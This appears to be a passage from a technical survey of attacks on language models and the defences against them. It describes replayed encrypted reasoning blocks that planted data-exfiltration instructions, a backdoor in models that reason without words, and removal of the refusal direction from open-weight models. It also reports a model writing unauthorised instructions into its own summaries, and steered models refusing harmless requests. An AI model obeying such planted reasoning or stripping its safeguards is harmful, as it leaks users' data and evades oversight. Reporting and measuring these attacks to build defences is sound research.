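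But the check covers only what the provider put into the block. Suppose an airline runs its support chatbot on one of these models. On Monday Ann proves who she is, and the model's hidden reasoning records that the customer has passed the identity check. On Tuesday Bob gets Ann's block and puts it in his own conversation. The tag is still valid because the provider made the block and nobody has changed it. The model now reads, as its own earlier reasoning, that the customer has passed the identity check. The tag proves where the block came from, but it can't prove that the block belongs in Bob's conversation if $a$ doesn't mention Ann or Monday.

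Reusing a genuine message in the wrong place is called a replay attack. Bob would need a way to insert data into the airline's exchange with the provider, and Green advises developers to make sure their chatbots' users can't do this.

### Blocks that worked almost anywhere

Green found in May 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI accepted unaltered blocks out of order, in new sessions and from other people's accounts. He concluded that each company was probably using one key for everybody. OpenAI also accepted blocks from one of its models in a conversation with another.

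A model that accepts a block doesn't necessarily use its contents, and most of Green's replayed blocks had no visible effect. But in one test, GPT-5.5 reasoned about a social security number in one account, and the number then appeared in a reply in a different account, where nobody had mentioned it. When Green moved blocks containing secrets he had told the model not to reveal, the model mostly still withheld them.

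Panfilov and colleagues overcame that obstacle by giving a strong model's block to a cheaper model from the same company and getting the cheaper one to write out what it had read. Companies train their strongest models hardest not to reveal their reasoning. In July 2026, nearly all Claude models could read one another's blocks. The exception was Claude Fable 5, whose blocks worked only with Fable 5 itself. All the Gemini models they tested could read one another's blocks, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models could read those of earlier generations.

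Panfilov and colleagues had no original traces to compare with the ones they recovered, but the providers bill for reasoning by length. Across 120 programming problems per model, the median recovered trace matched the billed length exactly, and between 82% and 89% of traces came within 5% of it. A model can invent plausible text when pressed, as Green found when he asked for secret system prompts that didn't exist. But invented traces would be unlikely to match the billed length so often, so most of the recovered text is probably close to the original.

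### Private data in public files

Developers often publish records of an AI agent's work so that others can reproduce it. Panfilov and colleagues collected records of 6,708 sessions from GitHub and Hugging Face, two sites for sharing code and data, and decoded the 315,320 reasoning blocks in them. They then searched the text with a language model, which identified 367 pieces of personal information and 182 credentials, such as passwords and access keys.

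Although some of the personal information belonged to invented people in benchmark tests, real users' sessions contained 62 API keys, 33 passwords and 30 personal email addresses. Only 0.3% of blocks contained anything private, but a session has many blocks, so about one session in twenty leaked something.

A person who publishes a session can delete a password from the visible text but can't see whether it is also in the encrypted part. By a wider count, the researchers recovered 704 private items from real sessions, of which 64 appeared nowhere in the visible conversation. Asking the agent to remove passwords from a session often made the leak worse, because the agent first listed them in its hidden reasoning, which the user then published with the rest.

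Encryption was supposed to keep this text from outsiders. In practice, the people who published it were the ones who couldn't read it.

### An instruction under a valid seal

The same flaw allowed an attacker to send instructions to somebody else's model. An attacker can't forge a reasoning block without the provider's key, but can send a message that leads the provider's own model to produce the reasoning the attacker wants. The provider then seals that reasoning as genuine.

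In one demonstration, Panfilov and colleagues got OpenAI's o4-mini to adopt, in its reasoning, a rule about sending copies of presentation files to an outside server. They moved the block containing that reasoning into a new conversation with GPT-5.6 Sol and asked for a script that adds a thank-you slide. The script added the slide and uploaded the presentation to the attacker's server, although nothing in the visible conversation mentioned uploading.

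They also hid an instruction in a block from Claude Haiku 4.5 near the end of a long research session, as if an attacker had published the session for others to continue. When Claude Opus 4.7 took over the session, it followed the instruction by keeping a log of its research methods and uploading the log after every change.

Replaying a reasoning block gives an outsider much of the power of the prefilling attacks in the last section, even on closed models. Unlike a CoT Forgery paragraph, the block contains a model's real reasoning, and the provider's software puts it where reasoning normally goes.

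We don't know how often the attack would work, because these are single demonstrations without a success rate. A matched control would put the same instruction in the same shared session as ordinary text, and the model might obey it just as often. Encryption most clearly helps the attacker by hiding the instruction, which a careful user could otherwise read before resuming the session.

Providers' summaries are a poor substitute for reading the trace. For one competition maths problem, the summary from Opus 4.8 describes an orderly geometric solution, but in the decoded trace the model begins by recalling that this is a known problem and stating the answer. Panfilov and colleagues report many unfaithful summaries but don't give a count.

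### What the fixes cost

The table lists the main changes that Panfilov and colleagues discuss.

| Change | What it prevents | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Bind each block to a user | Replaying blocks from another account | Colleagues can't resume each other's sessions unless the provider reissues the blocks |
| Bind it to the session and the previous block | Moving one block into another conversation | Branching or shortening a conversation needs special handling |
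| Bind it to a model | Using a weak model to read a strong one's trace | Switching models midway loses the reasoning |
| Keep traces on the provider's servers | Holding a block to replay at all | Storage, complexity and a conflict with promises not to retain data |
| Delete the trace after each reply | The same | The model has to work things out again |
| Retire the old keys | Decoding blocks that are already public | Old sessions can't continue with their reasoning |

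Binding a block to its user is the easiest fix to implement. The provider includes the account's identifier in the label $a$ and compares it with the account that sends the block back. Bob's attempt to use Ann's block would then fail, and so would an instruction planted from an attacker's account. Binding wouldn't stop users from decoding their own blocks, which is all a competitor needs for distillation.

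To tie blocks to a conversation as well, Panfilov and colleagues propose a chain. A hash is a short fingerprint of some data that changes if any of the data does. Leaving out some random values, the label on each block would contain

$$a_{k+1} = H(\text{user},\ \text{session},\ H(r_k))$$

where $H$ is the hash and $r_k$ is the reasoning in the previous block. If Bob moves Ann's fifth block into his conversation, the session is wrong and so is the block before it. Someone could still replay a whole conversation in order, since every link would match, so the chain raises the cost of extraction without ruling it out.

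Honest users also break the chain when they go back and try a different question, or when their software removes old material to make room. If the third block disappears, the label on the fourth no longer matches anything. Panfilov and colleagues suggest that the provider keep a small fingerprint of the whole set and check only that the surviving blocks are in the right order. *FlashProve-Next* (2026), a November design for replies that customers can verify, likewise ties reasoning to the model, session, turn and history. The customer's software has to keep the latest verified record to detect that someone has rolled the conversation back.

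One of their proposals, that the provider never accept the same block twice even within a session, goes too far. Ordinary programs send the same blocks back with every request, so a strict version of this rule would stop normal conversations.

Binding also does not check the content of a block. *OpenAI Compaction Flaw Exposed AI Reasoning to Researchers* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that an unreleased OpenAI model occasionally wrote unauthorised instructions into its own summaries of long conversations during training. One was to ignore the developer's messages. Such text would pass every origin check, because the right model wrote it in the right conversation. Reasoning influenced by a hostile web page would pass for the same reason.

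### After the August disclosure

The providers didn't act on Green's report in May. OpenAI told him it couldn't reproduce his results, and Anthropic said it saw no security implications in replays, although it might warn developers in its documentation. But all the providers acknowledged Panfilov and colleagues' report, and the attacks had stopped working by August 2026. The companies had tightened their checks, for example by adding session information so that a block is valid only in its own conversation and for the model that made it.

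OpenAI's August fix didn't cover compaction, an API feature that compresses a long conversation into an encrypted item. According to Mascellino, the security firm Xint put reasoning from GPT-5.6 Sol into such an item and recovered it through two older models. OpenAI closed the gap on 23 October and paid Xint $6,000. The episode suggests that providers need to protect every route by which reasoning can leave and return, including convenience features.

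Some of the drawbacks in the table now occur in practice. Anthropic's *Release notes* warn developers that Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November, return an error if a program changes an earlier message and then sends back a later reasoning block from one of them. The API also drops these models' reasoning when a conversation moves to an older or smaller model.

A conversation that moves from a weaker model to Fable 5.2 keeps the weaker model's reasoning. That makes sense for secrecy, because the company most wants to protect its strongest model's reasoning. But Panfilov and colleagues carried their hidden instructions from weaker models to stronger ones. The rule about models lets such a reasoning block through, so protection against that attack now depends on the user and session checks.

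Later attempts at extraction have been less successful. *RECAST*, published in October 2026, reports that three methods, including replay, recovered no reasoning from Claude Sonnet 5.5. The paper attributes this to limits of the standard interface the researchers used, so the tests don't cover every way of sending a block. The researchers then asked models to reconstruct a plausible line of reasoning from the final answer, which avoids the encrypted trace.

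Even if every block stayed in its proper place, the model would still have to read the trace, so someone might prompt it to reveal the contents. Panfilov and colleagues call such reasoning "semi-hidden" for this reason.

Green found that the length of the reasoning can also reveal secrets. He gave a model a secret number and told it never to reveal it. Then, posing as a user, he asked it to do a long calculation if a particular binary digit of the number was 1 and a short one if it was 0. The visible reply was the same in both cases, but for a 1 the encrypted block was longer and the reply took longer to arrive. With ten trials for each of eight digits, he could tell the ones from the zeros. An attacker who can see only the chat window could time the replies. Better encryption wouldn't hide the delay, since it comes from the reasoning itself.

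### Reasoning without words

Some experimental models never produce a readable trace. Instead of writing out tokens, COCONUT, a design from 2024, feeds the model's last list of activations straight back in as the next input:

$$h_{k+1} = F(x, h_1, \dots, h_k)$$

Here $x$ is the question and each $h_k$ is one step of reasoning. After a fixed number of steps, the model answers in words. This takes far fewer steps than writing out the reasoning, and it leaves no reasoning text for a person to read or a forger to copy.

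Parekh (2026), in *Thinking Wrong in Silence*, built a backdoor for such models called ThoughtSteer. The attacker trains a model and publishes it for others to use. Every language model has an embedding table, which gives each token a row of numbers that represents it inside the network. ThoughtSteer picks one rare token as the trigger and replaces its row $e$ with a new one, $\varphi$, which it learns together with the rest of the weights. Apart from settings that balance the three terms, training minimises

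$$L = L_{\text{clean}} + L_{\text{poison}}(\varphi) + \|\varphi - e\|^2$$

The first term rewards correct answers to ordinary questions, and the second rewards the attacker's answers to questions containing the trigger. The third keeps the new row close to the old one. After the attacker saves $\varphi$ in the table, the model runs on ordinary software and gives the attacker's answers only when someone types the trigger.

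In the table below, attack success is the share of correctly answered questions that switch to the attacker's answer when the trigger is present.

| Model and task | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (124M), true-or-false logic | 100% | 99.5% | 100% |
| GPT-2 (124M), multiple-choice logic | 99.5% | 98.5% | 100% |
| Llama 3.2 (1B), school maths | 34% | 34% | 100% |
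| Llama 3.2 (3B), school maths | 50% | 50.5% | 99.7% |

The backdoor also worked between 94% and 100% of the time on three other maths tests, without further training. On GPT-2, 25 rounds of training on clean examples at normal settings did not remove it, and only unusually aggressive training did.

A model can still be attacked this way when it reasons without words, and it is unclear whether the attack becomes easier. Parekh argues that silent reasoning creates a new kind of vulnerability, but somebody who controls a model's training can also plant a backdoor in a model that reasons in words. A matched control would train the same base model to reason with and without words, give the attacker the same number of poisoned examples in each case and compare the success rates. The silent-reasoning models are also small research models, and Parekh notes that no commercial system used such designs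 as of April 2026.

The defender certainly loses the chance to notice something odd in the trace, and reading the vectors one at a time does not replace it. When Parekh translated each vector into the multiple-choice answer it pointed to, every answer was correct. The model's final answer was still always wrong, because the backdoor worked through the vectors in combination.

A model that reasons without words might be safer against outsiders, since a forger would have no reasoning style to imitate. But it would still read ordinary text, so wordless reasoning would not prevent the forged user messages that Edelman and colleagues tested.

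Parekh tried five defences on the GPT-2 models, including adding noise, pruning parts of the network and removing the direction associated with the trigger. None reduced the attack without lowering normal accuracy. On the 3B model, a simple classifier separated triggered questions from normal ones perfectly, but it had to be trained on labelled examples of both, and a defender who has those examples already knows the trigger.

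Parekh also offers a proof that any working backdoor leaves a detectable trace in the final vector $h$. It gives less help than it seems to. The model picks the answer $y$ with the highest score $W_y \cdot h$, so if the trigger changes the answer from $\hat{y}$ to $y^*$, the quantity

$$(W_{y^*} - W_{\hat{y}}) \cdot h$$

is negative without the trigger and positive with it. But the same is true of any two innocent questions whose answers are $\hat{y}$ and $y^*$. The difference shows that the answer changed, which could be for a perfectly good reason.

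The most practical check is to inspect the embedding table rather than the reasoning. ThoughtSteer changes one row of the table, so a defender can look for a row that is unlike the others or differs from the same row in the original model. The defender doesn't need to know the trigger or run the model. The check works best on a modified version of a well-known model, because a model that the attacker trained from scratch has no clean original to compare it with.

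## The refusal direction in open-weight models

Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, and some then publish the weights. Anyone who downloads the weights can look for what causes the refusals and remove it. In 2024, researchers found that refusal in 13 open-weight models depended largely on one direction in the residual stream. Their paper also showed how to delete that direction, which makes it the clearest case of an interpretability result that can be used as an attack.

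### Subtracting two averages

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) ran each model on harmful and harmless instructions. They recorded the activations just before the model replied and averaged them separately for the harmful and harmless sets. Like many steering vectors, the refusal direction $r$ is the difference between the two averages, here rescaled to length one. This direction differs slightly from layer to layer, so they tested the candidates on separate instructions and kept the one that best controlled refusal while changing little else.

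To remove the direction from an activation $x$, they measured how much of it $x$ contained and subtracted that amount:

$$x' = x - (r \cdot x)\,r$$

If $r$ is $(1, 0)$ and $x$ is $(3, 5)$, the result is $(0, 5)$, with the refusal part removed and the rest unchanged. Doing this throughout the network made models that had refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests largely stop refusing. Adding the direction made models refuse harmless requests. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the health benefits of yoga, on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous. Since the direction can switch refusal on and off, it must help cause refusal.

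An attacker can make the removal permanent by applying the same projection to every weight matrix that writes to the residual stream:

$$W' = W - r\,r^{\top} W$$

The edited model runs on ordinary software. Practitioners call this kind of edit abliteration. For the largest model in each of five families, scores on three tests of knowledge, science and maths stayed within 1.5 points of the original model's. Scores on a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods fell by 1 to 3.5 points.

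On HarmBench, the edit succeeded on 79% of requests to Qwen 7B but only 23% of those to Llama-2 7B, which had a system prompt with safety guidelines. Without that prompt, it succeeded on 80% of requests to Llama. Someone running their own copy can leave the prompt out.

The refusal direction is named for what it does. Arditi and colleagues say it might represent something like harm or danger. An attacker doesn't need to know what the direction represents, but does need to know that refusal lies along one, which interpretability research showed. The attacker also needs a list of harmful requests and a list of harmless ones.

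### What the direction saves an attacker

Fine-tuning is the natural control for attacks that use the refusal direction, because it requires the same access to the weights but doesn't involve examining activations. The attacker trains the model on harmful requests and answers until it stops refusing. Researchers had already removed refusals this way before anyone found the direction.

Two teams have each tried both fine-tuning and an attack on the refusal direction on a single undefended model. In *INSEP*, Brugere, Jiang and colleagues (2026) scored the harmfulness of a small Llama model's answers from 0 to 1. The score was 0.73 after a short round of fine-tuning and 0.83 after the strongest attack on the refusal direction. In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) got harmful answers to 77% of requests by fine-tuning an 8B Llama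 model and 99% by removing the direction.

Both comparisons favour attacks that use the refusal direction because they allow them more attempts than fine-tuning. Brugere's team took the best result from several removal attacks. Kuo, Smith and Yadav's method counts a request as answered if any of up to 96 differently edited copies of the model answers it. The gap might shrink or disappear if both approaches had the same number of attempts, so there is little evidence that knowing the direction helps an attacker more than fine-tuning would.

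Removing the refusal direction does save an attacker work. Arditi and colleagues did it without training the model or using examples of harmful answers, and they estimate that editing a 70B model costs less than $5 in computing. They conclude that their method makes attacks slightly easier but doesn't substantially change the risk of publishing weights. That seems right for a determined attacker, who could have fine-tuned the model anyway.

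*Decoy Direction Optimization* (Muhamed, Diab and Smith, 2026) reports that thousands of models with their refusals removed are available to download. *Fool's Gold* (Russinovich, 2026) says that such copies appear within days of nearly every popular release. Most people who download one have never removed a direction or fine-tuned a model. They don't need to, because one person can spend five dollars to make a copy that all of them can use.

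The saving may be getting smaller, too. Russinovich cites a training method that removes refusals using a single prompt and no example answers.

### Many directions, or one neuron

*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computes directions for 11 kinds of refusal and finds that they differ, so describing refusal as a single direction is a simplification. Refusals on safety grounds resemble one another more than they resemble refusals of tasks the model can't do. But steering along any of the 11 directions gives much the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones, so an attacker may not need to tell them apart.

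An attacker can also target a single neuron, which is much smaller than a direction. A neuron is one number computed inside a layer. In *A Single Neuron Is Sufficient to Bypass Safety Alignment*, Kazemi, Chegini and Safi (2026) looked for neurons that behaved differently on harmful and harmless prompts and whose value strongly affected the probability of a refusal phrase. A large model has over two million neurons of the kind they searched. They took the five best candidates in each model, chose one using a validation set, and tested it on 100 new requests.

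Changing that one neuron succeeded 91.7% of the time on average across seven models, compared with 93.1% for removing the whole direction. Holding the neuron at a constant value lowered the models' scores on a test of general knowledge by 8.8 points. Adjusting it according to how strongly each prompt activated it reduced the drop to 0.6 points and still succeeded about 90% of the time.

The neuron has a readable meaning. In Llama-3.1-8B, it responds to a question about how to murder someone, but not to one about where to find a murder of crows. Kazemi and colleagues found it without using this meaning, by looking only at its activity and its effect on refusal. In the four models whose earlier versions were public, the neuron already separated most harmful prompts from harmless ones before safety training. That training seems to have connected an existing signal to refusal.

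### Models that reason before refusing

Whether a reasoning model refuses can also be settled while it writes its trace. In *Adversarial Manipulation of Reasoning Models using Internal Representations*, Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) studied an 8B model from DeepSeek's R1-based family. They compared its activations early in its reasoning on harmful requests it later refused with those on harmful requests it answered. The difference gave them a "caution" direction, strongest where the trace contained legal or ethical concerns.

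Removing this direction raised the harm score of the answers from 0.00 to 0.78. Removing it only while the model was reasoning, and not while it wrote the answer, still raised the score to 0.69. Removing a direction computed the same way at the end of the prompt raised it to only 0.06. In this model, then, much of the decision to refuse happens during the reasoning.

In *Beyond a Single Direction*, a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026) separated the effects of the activations and the trace. They took 100 harmful requests that the same model normally refused, steered the model away from refusal, and varied what happened to the trace.

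| Steering during the answer | Reasoning trace | Requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| No | Original | 0% |
| Yes | Original | 39% |
| Yes | Removed | 70% |
| Yes | Rewritten under steering | 94% |
| No | Rewritten under steering | 48% |

The original trace argues for refusing, and with it in place steering usually failed. When the model could write a new trace under steering, 94% of refusals turned into answers. The new trace still worked on 48% of requests after the steering stopped. (The abstract describes this as 48% of the effect, but it is 48% of the requests, or about half of the effect.)

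So refusal in this model lies in both the activations and the reasoning trace. This protects the model against someone who can change only the activations, but it also gives an attacker two things to change. The last row of the table shows what is in effect a prefilling attack, using text that the steered model wrote. Peng and colleagues' experiments suggest that unsafe reasoning from another model might have the same effect. Using such a trace as a control would show whether steering adds anything to the text beyond making it compliant.

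The two studies seem to disagree about the end of the prompt, where Yamaguchi's team found almost nothing useful and Yang and Meier's team found a direction that worked well. Yamaguchi's team took the difference between refused harmful requests and answered ones, whereas Yang and Meier's team took the difference between harmful requests and harmless ones. At the end of the prompt, the model may already represent that a request is harmful, but not yet whether it will refuse. Both studies used the same small model, so the pattern may not hold for other models.

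### Training refusal to survive removal

A single direction may capture so much partly because refusals are so alike, with most beginning with some version of "I'm sorry, but I can't". In *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks*, Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025) trained three small models to give a neutral overview of the topic, then refuse, then explain why, hoping that these longer refusals would spread the signal over more directions.

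After removal of the direction, the three defended models still refused 91–97% of harmful questions, compared with 14–21% for the ordinary versions. The removal also damaged the defended models more than the ordinary ones. The defended Llama-2 7B lost about five points on a general-knowledge test, and 11% of its answers were no longer coherent. This damage favours the defence because it leaves the attacker with a worse model. But Abu Shairah's team tested only one removal method.

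Another approach is to simulate the attack during training. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces DeepRefusal, which deletes the refusal direction at randomly chosen layers and tokens while teaching the model to refuse. Some training examples also begin with part of a harmful answer. The model has to learn to refuse using the information that remains. Across four model families and six attacks, this cut attack success rates by about 95%.

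Xie and colleagues compute the refusal direction once, before training, because recomputing it during training proved unstable. Brugere and colleagues object that a defence trained against one estimate of the direction may not withstand another, since an attacker can compute a new one from the finished model.

ART, the method that Kuo, Smith and Yadav propose, does recompute the direction during training. At each step it finds the layer where removal does the most harm, removes the direction there, and trains the model so that the damaged version is less likely to produce harmful text. They also combined it with TAR, an older defence that rehearses fine-tuning attacks. These are the success rates on the 8B Llama model:

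| Attack | No defence | TAR | ART | TAR with ART |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 76.6% | 50.4% | 76.8% | 43.0% |
| Removing the direction | 99.0% | 83.0% | 65.0% | 67.0% |

ART does nothing against fine-tuning, which makes sense because its training doesn't include fine-tuning attacks. Even with both defences, removing the direction succeeded on 67.0% of requests, again counting the best of many edited copies. Elsewhere in the paper, a single edit chosen in advance succeeded on 6% of requests to a TAR model, compared with 26% for the best of 96. The paper also reports two very different results for TAR, 26% and 83%, on what appears to be the same test, so the exact numbers deserve some caution.

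In the same study, TAR also lowered the 8B model's score on general knowledge from 68% to 47%, a large enough drop that few people would choose to use the model.

### Giving the attacker a false direction

The attacker has to estimate the refusal direction from the model's average activations on harmful and harmless prompts, and a defender can tamper with those averages. Decoy Direction Optimization, a method by Muhamed and colleagues, repurposes a few neurons that contribute little to the model. Each one measures the strength of the model's refusal signal and adds a decoy vector at right angles to the refusal direction. The decoy grows roughly with the square of the signal, so it is large on harmful prompts and small on harmless ones. When the attacker subtracts one average from the other, the result points mostly along the decoy.

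Suppose the attacker's estimate $d$ has length one and an overlap of 0.6 with the true direction, meaning $d \cdot r = 0.6$. Take an activation that is pure refusal, $x = r$. Projecting out the estimate leaves

$$x' = r - 0.6\,d$$

and the refusal component of what is left is

$$r \cdot x' = 1 - 0.6 \times 0.6 = 0.64$$

The share of the refusal component that remains is one minus the square of the overlap, which here is 64%. An overlap of 0.9 would leave 19%, and an overlap of zero would leave all of it.

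Real harmful prompts also contain the decoy, which makes the defence look worse. Let $u$ be the decoy direction, at right angles to $r$, so that $d = 0.6r + 0.8u$. If the activation contains equal amounts of refusal and decoy, $x = r + u$, then $d \cdot x$ is 1.4 and the refusal component falls to $1 - 1.4 \times 0.6 = 0.16$, so the same cut now removes 84% of it. Muhamed's team prove that strong decoys keep the overlap small, but a small overlap doesn't guarantee that refusal survives when the decoy is large. Later layers may restore the refusal signal after the cut, which would help explain why the defence works as well as it does in tests.

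On Llama-3-8B, decoys reduced the standard attack's success rate from 85% to 1.8%, and the rate stayed below 10% on all six model families in the main tests. Decoys pointing in random directions reduced it only to 72%, so the defender has to optimise them. Each run of the method takes about two minutes on one graphics processor. The defended Llama answered 92% of harmless questions that merely sounded dangerous, compared with 95% before.

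An attacker who suspects a decoy can remove the first estimate of the refusal direction, compute a new one from the altered model, and repeat. Over eight rounds, this attack's success rate rose to 65% against a version of the defence with more varied decoys. The rate was 58% against the best trained defence in the same test, so decoys did only slightly worse and took far less computation. An automated search for the best weight edit succeeded 18% of the time against the simpler decoy version, down from 89% with no defence.

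In *Abliteration Mitigation via Refusal Aliases*, Truong (2026) also tries to obscure the direction by replacing the activations that cause refusal with random stand-ins and adjusting later layers to work with them. After an attack, the method improved refusal scores by only 2 points on one model and 15 on another.

### Removing the signal

INSEP, the defence that Brugere's team developed at the bank J.P. Morgan, tries to leave the attacker nothing to estimate. It measures how far apart harmful and harmless prompts lie along the refusal direction. With $p = r \cdot x$ for each prompt, the separability is

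$$s = \frac{(\bar{p}_{\text{harmful}} - \bar{p}_{\text{harmless}})^2}{\mathrm{Var}_{\text{harmful}}(p) + \mathrm{Var}_{\text{harmless}}(p)}$$

If the averages are 5 and 1 and both variances are 1, then $s$ is 8. If training moves the averages to 3.2 and 2.8, $s$ falls to 0.08 and the two groups mostly overlap. At each step, INSEP picks the prompts that are still easiest to separate, recomputes the direction and pushes the groups together. Other parts of the training keep the model refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones, so the model has to tell them apart in some other way.

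Brugere and colleagues compared seven defences under five attacks on eight models, from 1B to 14B parameters. Four attacks edit the weights and the fifth prefills the reply. Besides INSEP, ART and Truong's aliases, they tested ReFAT, which also trains models against removal of the refusal direction, and three broader methods, Representation Rerouting, LAT and Booster. Their overall score runs from 0 to 1 and is higher for models with low harm, coherent and direct answers, few needless refusals and good general knowledge. The last two columns give harm scores on the smallest Llama model (lower is safer).

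| Defence | Overall score, eight models | Harm after the worst weight edit | Harm after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.47 | 0.83 | 0.73 |
| INSEP | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.72 |
| Representation Rerouting | 0.56 | 0.29 | 0.71 |
| ART | 0.56 | 0.05 | 0.76 |
| LAT | 0.52 | 0.00 | 0.79 |
| Booster | 0.47 | 0.70 | 0.76 |
| ReFAT | 0.39 | 0.64 | 0.77 |
| Refusal aliases | 0.38 | 0.53 | 0.72 |

INSEP has the highest overall score on all eight models. LAT's perfect harm score is misleading, because after the attack the model defended with LAT refused every request, including harmless ones. Every defence except INSEP scored lower overall than no defence on at least one model, which is a good reason to measure more than harm.

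The benchmark's designers also designed INSEP, the winning defence, and some of their choices help it. INSEP's training includes prefilled replies, one of the five attacks, and the other defences include nothing equivalent. The attackers' prompts come largely from the same collections as INSEP's training prompts. None of the attackers optimises a new direction against the defended model. The comparison also leaves out DeepRefusal, extended refusals and Muhamed's decoys, which came out after the tests.

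The last column matters most to anyone publishing weights, because it shows that fine-tuning undid every defence. All seven finished within 0.07 of the undefended model, and four were slightly worse than it. The result comes from one small model, and Brugere's team treat fine-tuning as a separate threat, but it suggests that hiding the direction mainly removes the easier attack and leaves fine-tuning as effective as before.

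### Letting the attack succeed

Russinovich, who works at Microsoft, assumes that the attacker will remove the model's refusals and tries to make the resulting answers useless. A model with his defence, Fool's Gold, behaves normally as released. Once its refusals are removed, it answers dangerous requests fluently but often gets some critical detail wrong.

A model can learn to change its behaviour when an attack removes its refusal direction. Russinovich trained a model to write a harmless marker phrase in response to certain prompts, but only while a simulated attack was removing that direction. The trained model wrote the phrase in 0.55% of replies before a real attack and 99.98% afterwards. When he trained the same behaviour without the simulation, the phrase appeared in 78% of replies before the attack and almost none afterwards. Fool's Gold uses the same kind of simulation to train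 a model to give false answers instead of a marker phrase.

Seven of eight models met the targets set in advance. In those seven, 51–90% of answers to dangerous requests contained a flaw that a judge considered fatal. Undefended models also make such mistakes, but the defence raised the share of fatally flawed answers by 27 to 84 percentage points.

An attacker can ask the same question many times and combine the answers. With 64 attempts per question, this recovered a fully usable procedure for 8.3% of prompts on Qwen3-14B, and for considerably more on some other models. Someone able to check every detail could recover one for 42% of prompts, but the need to check is what makes such answers hard to use.

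The defence offers no protection if a clean copy of the same model is already public, so it suits only new releases. Wrong instructions can also be dangerous, and Russinovich says safe use would need closer supervision of the false answers than he provides.

### Are newer models harder to strip?

Refusal should be harder to remove from recent models if developers adopted such defences or if ordinary safety training improved. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (Young, 2026) tested this on five pairs of older and newer models from the Qwen, Gemma, OLMo and Mistral families. The study gave every removal method the same prompts and nominally the same search budget, then counted how many of 972 harmful requests each edited model still refused.

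After direction-based removal, the newer models' refusal rates ranged from 1 percentage point lower to 37 points higher than their predecessors' rates. Only the increase for OLMo was clearly larger than the variation between runs. The increase for Gemma came from a set of requests for malicious code that Young compiled, and it reversed on the public test sets. So removal has become harder for some models, but there is no consistent trend.

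Young also tried an edit that computes no refusal direction. It adjusts the weights until harmful prompts produce internal outputs like those of harmless ones. This is a closer control than fine-tuning because it uses the same prompts and budget as the direction-based edits. With this edit, the newer models ranged from 26 points less refusal to 34 points more. Compared with the direction-based methods, it lost less of its effect on the newer model in the Gemma and OLMo pairs, more in one of the two Qwen pairs, and about as much in the other two pairs. Editing without a direction therefore didn't consistently help the attacker, although Young ran this method only once per model.

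### Whether the defences blind auditors

Defenders also use the refusal direction. *Revisiting JBShield* (2026) describes a detector that compares a prompt's activations with the refusal direction at each layer and flags unusual patterns, which can reveal a jailbreak. The neuron that Kazemi's team used to switch off refusal in Llama-3.1-8B can also detect harmful prompts. It caught 95% of them in a public test, compared with 83% for a dedicated safety classifier, though with more false alarms. A defence that hides these features from attackers might also prevent defenders from using them for detection.

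An auditor who downloads a model with decoys and subtracts the averages will get the same false refusal direction as an attacker. Muhamed and colleagues found that this estimate had almost no overlap with the true direction in the middle layers of three models. The developer still knows the true direction and could share it privately with auditors, as long as nobody leaked it.

INSEP leaves no such secret to share, because it reduces the difference between harmful and harmless prompts along the direction. Brugere's team measure that reduction as a loss for the attacker, but it would also weaken a monitor that relies on the same difference. They also cite work by Bailey and colleagues in which activations changed enough to evade the classifiers reading them, while the model's behaviour stayed the same. Brugere's team write that INSEP trains for this property.

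Abu Shairah and colleagues measured the distance between a model's average activations on harmful and harmless prompts before any attack. Training on longer refusals shrank this distance by a third in Llama-2 7B, by a fifth in the 3B Qwen model, and hardly at all in the 1.5B Qwen model. The two sets of activations remained well apart in all three models.

Fool's Gold could mislead evaluators who remove a model's refusals to find out how much it could help a criminal. The defence would give them mostly wrong answers, so they might conclude that the model knows less than it does. The developer could avoid this by giving them the original version of the model.

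These measurements cover only an auditor who uses the attacker's own method, not one with a better monitor. To test a better monitor, one could count how many harmful prompts the JBShield detector or Kazemi's neuron catches before and after each defence, then retrain it on the defended model and count again. Retraining might restore much of any lost detection ability, since the model must still distinguish harmful requests to refuse them. Anyone with the weights could train the same monitor, but that wouldn't necessarily give them an attack, because a monitor can combine activations in complicated ways that leave no single direction to delete. Brugere's team know of no weight-editing attack that locates refusal in that way.

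## Products that let users turn concepts up or down

Removing a model's refusal direction takes a copy of the weights and some programming. Two companies have made it much easier to edit a model's internals. Goodfire ran a service that let customers turn labelled features of a Llama model up or down over the internet. Guide Labs published Steerling-8B, a language model with named concepts built in. Both companies promoted these controls partly as a way to make models safer.

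### Goodfire's Ember

The service, Ember, ran Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B on Goodfire's servers. Goodfire had trained sparse autoencoders on these models and labelled the features, so a customer who wanted shorter replies could turn up "conciseness". Goodfire said at launch that customers could also describe the behaviour they wanted in a short prompt, and that an automatic mode would look for suitable features and strengths.

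Goodfire's *Feature Steering for Reliable and Expressive AI Engineering* makes the commercial case for feature steering. Customers can turn up a feature such as conciseness by degrees, whereas in a prompt they can only include or omit a request for a concise answer. A company that serves ten groups of people could store ten feature settings instead of maintaining ten prompts.

Goodfire also suggested using Ember against jailbreaks, by turning up the model's refusal feature whenever the activations looked like those of a jailbreak. An attacker would want to turn the same feature down, so the safety of such a service depends on which features it offers and what else it checks. McGrath's *Our Approach to Safety at Goodfire* reports that Goodfire removed features associated with dangerous content, explicit material and malicious behaviour, and filtered both what users typed and what the model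 replied. Safety researchers could apply for access to the removed features.

In February 2026, Goodfire announced that it had deprecated its feature-steering demo and API. It gave no reason. The features are still available because Goodfire also published its autoencoders, and anyone who runs Llama on their own machine can use them without Goodfire's filters.

### The "brand identity" feature

Removing harmful features works only if a feature's label shows whether it is dangerous. Korznikov and colleagues used Ember at its default settings to turn up a feature called "brand identity", which a company might use to control its assistant's writing style. Llama 3.1 8B then complied with five harmful requests that it normally refused, including one for a scam email. Its answers often began with a disclaimer, such as a note that the text was hypothetical.

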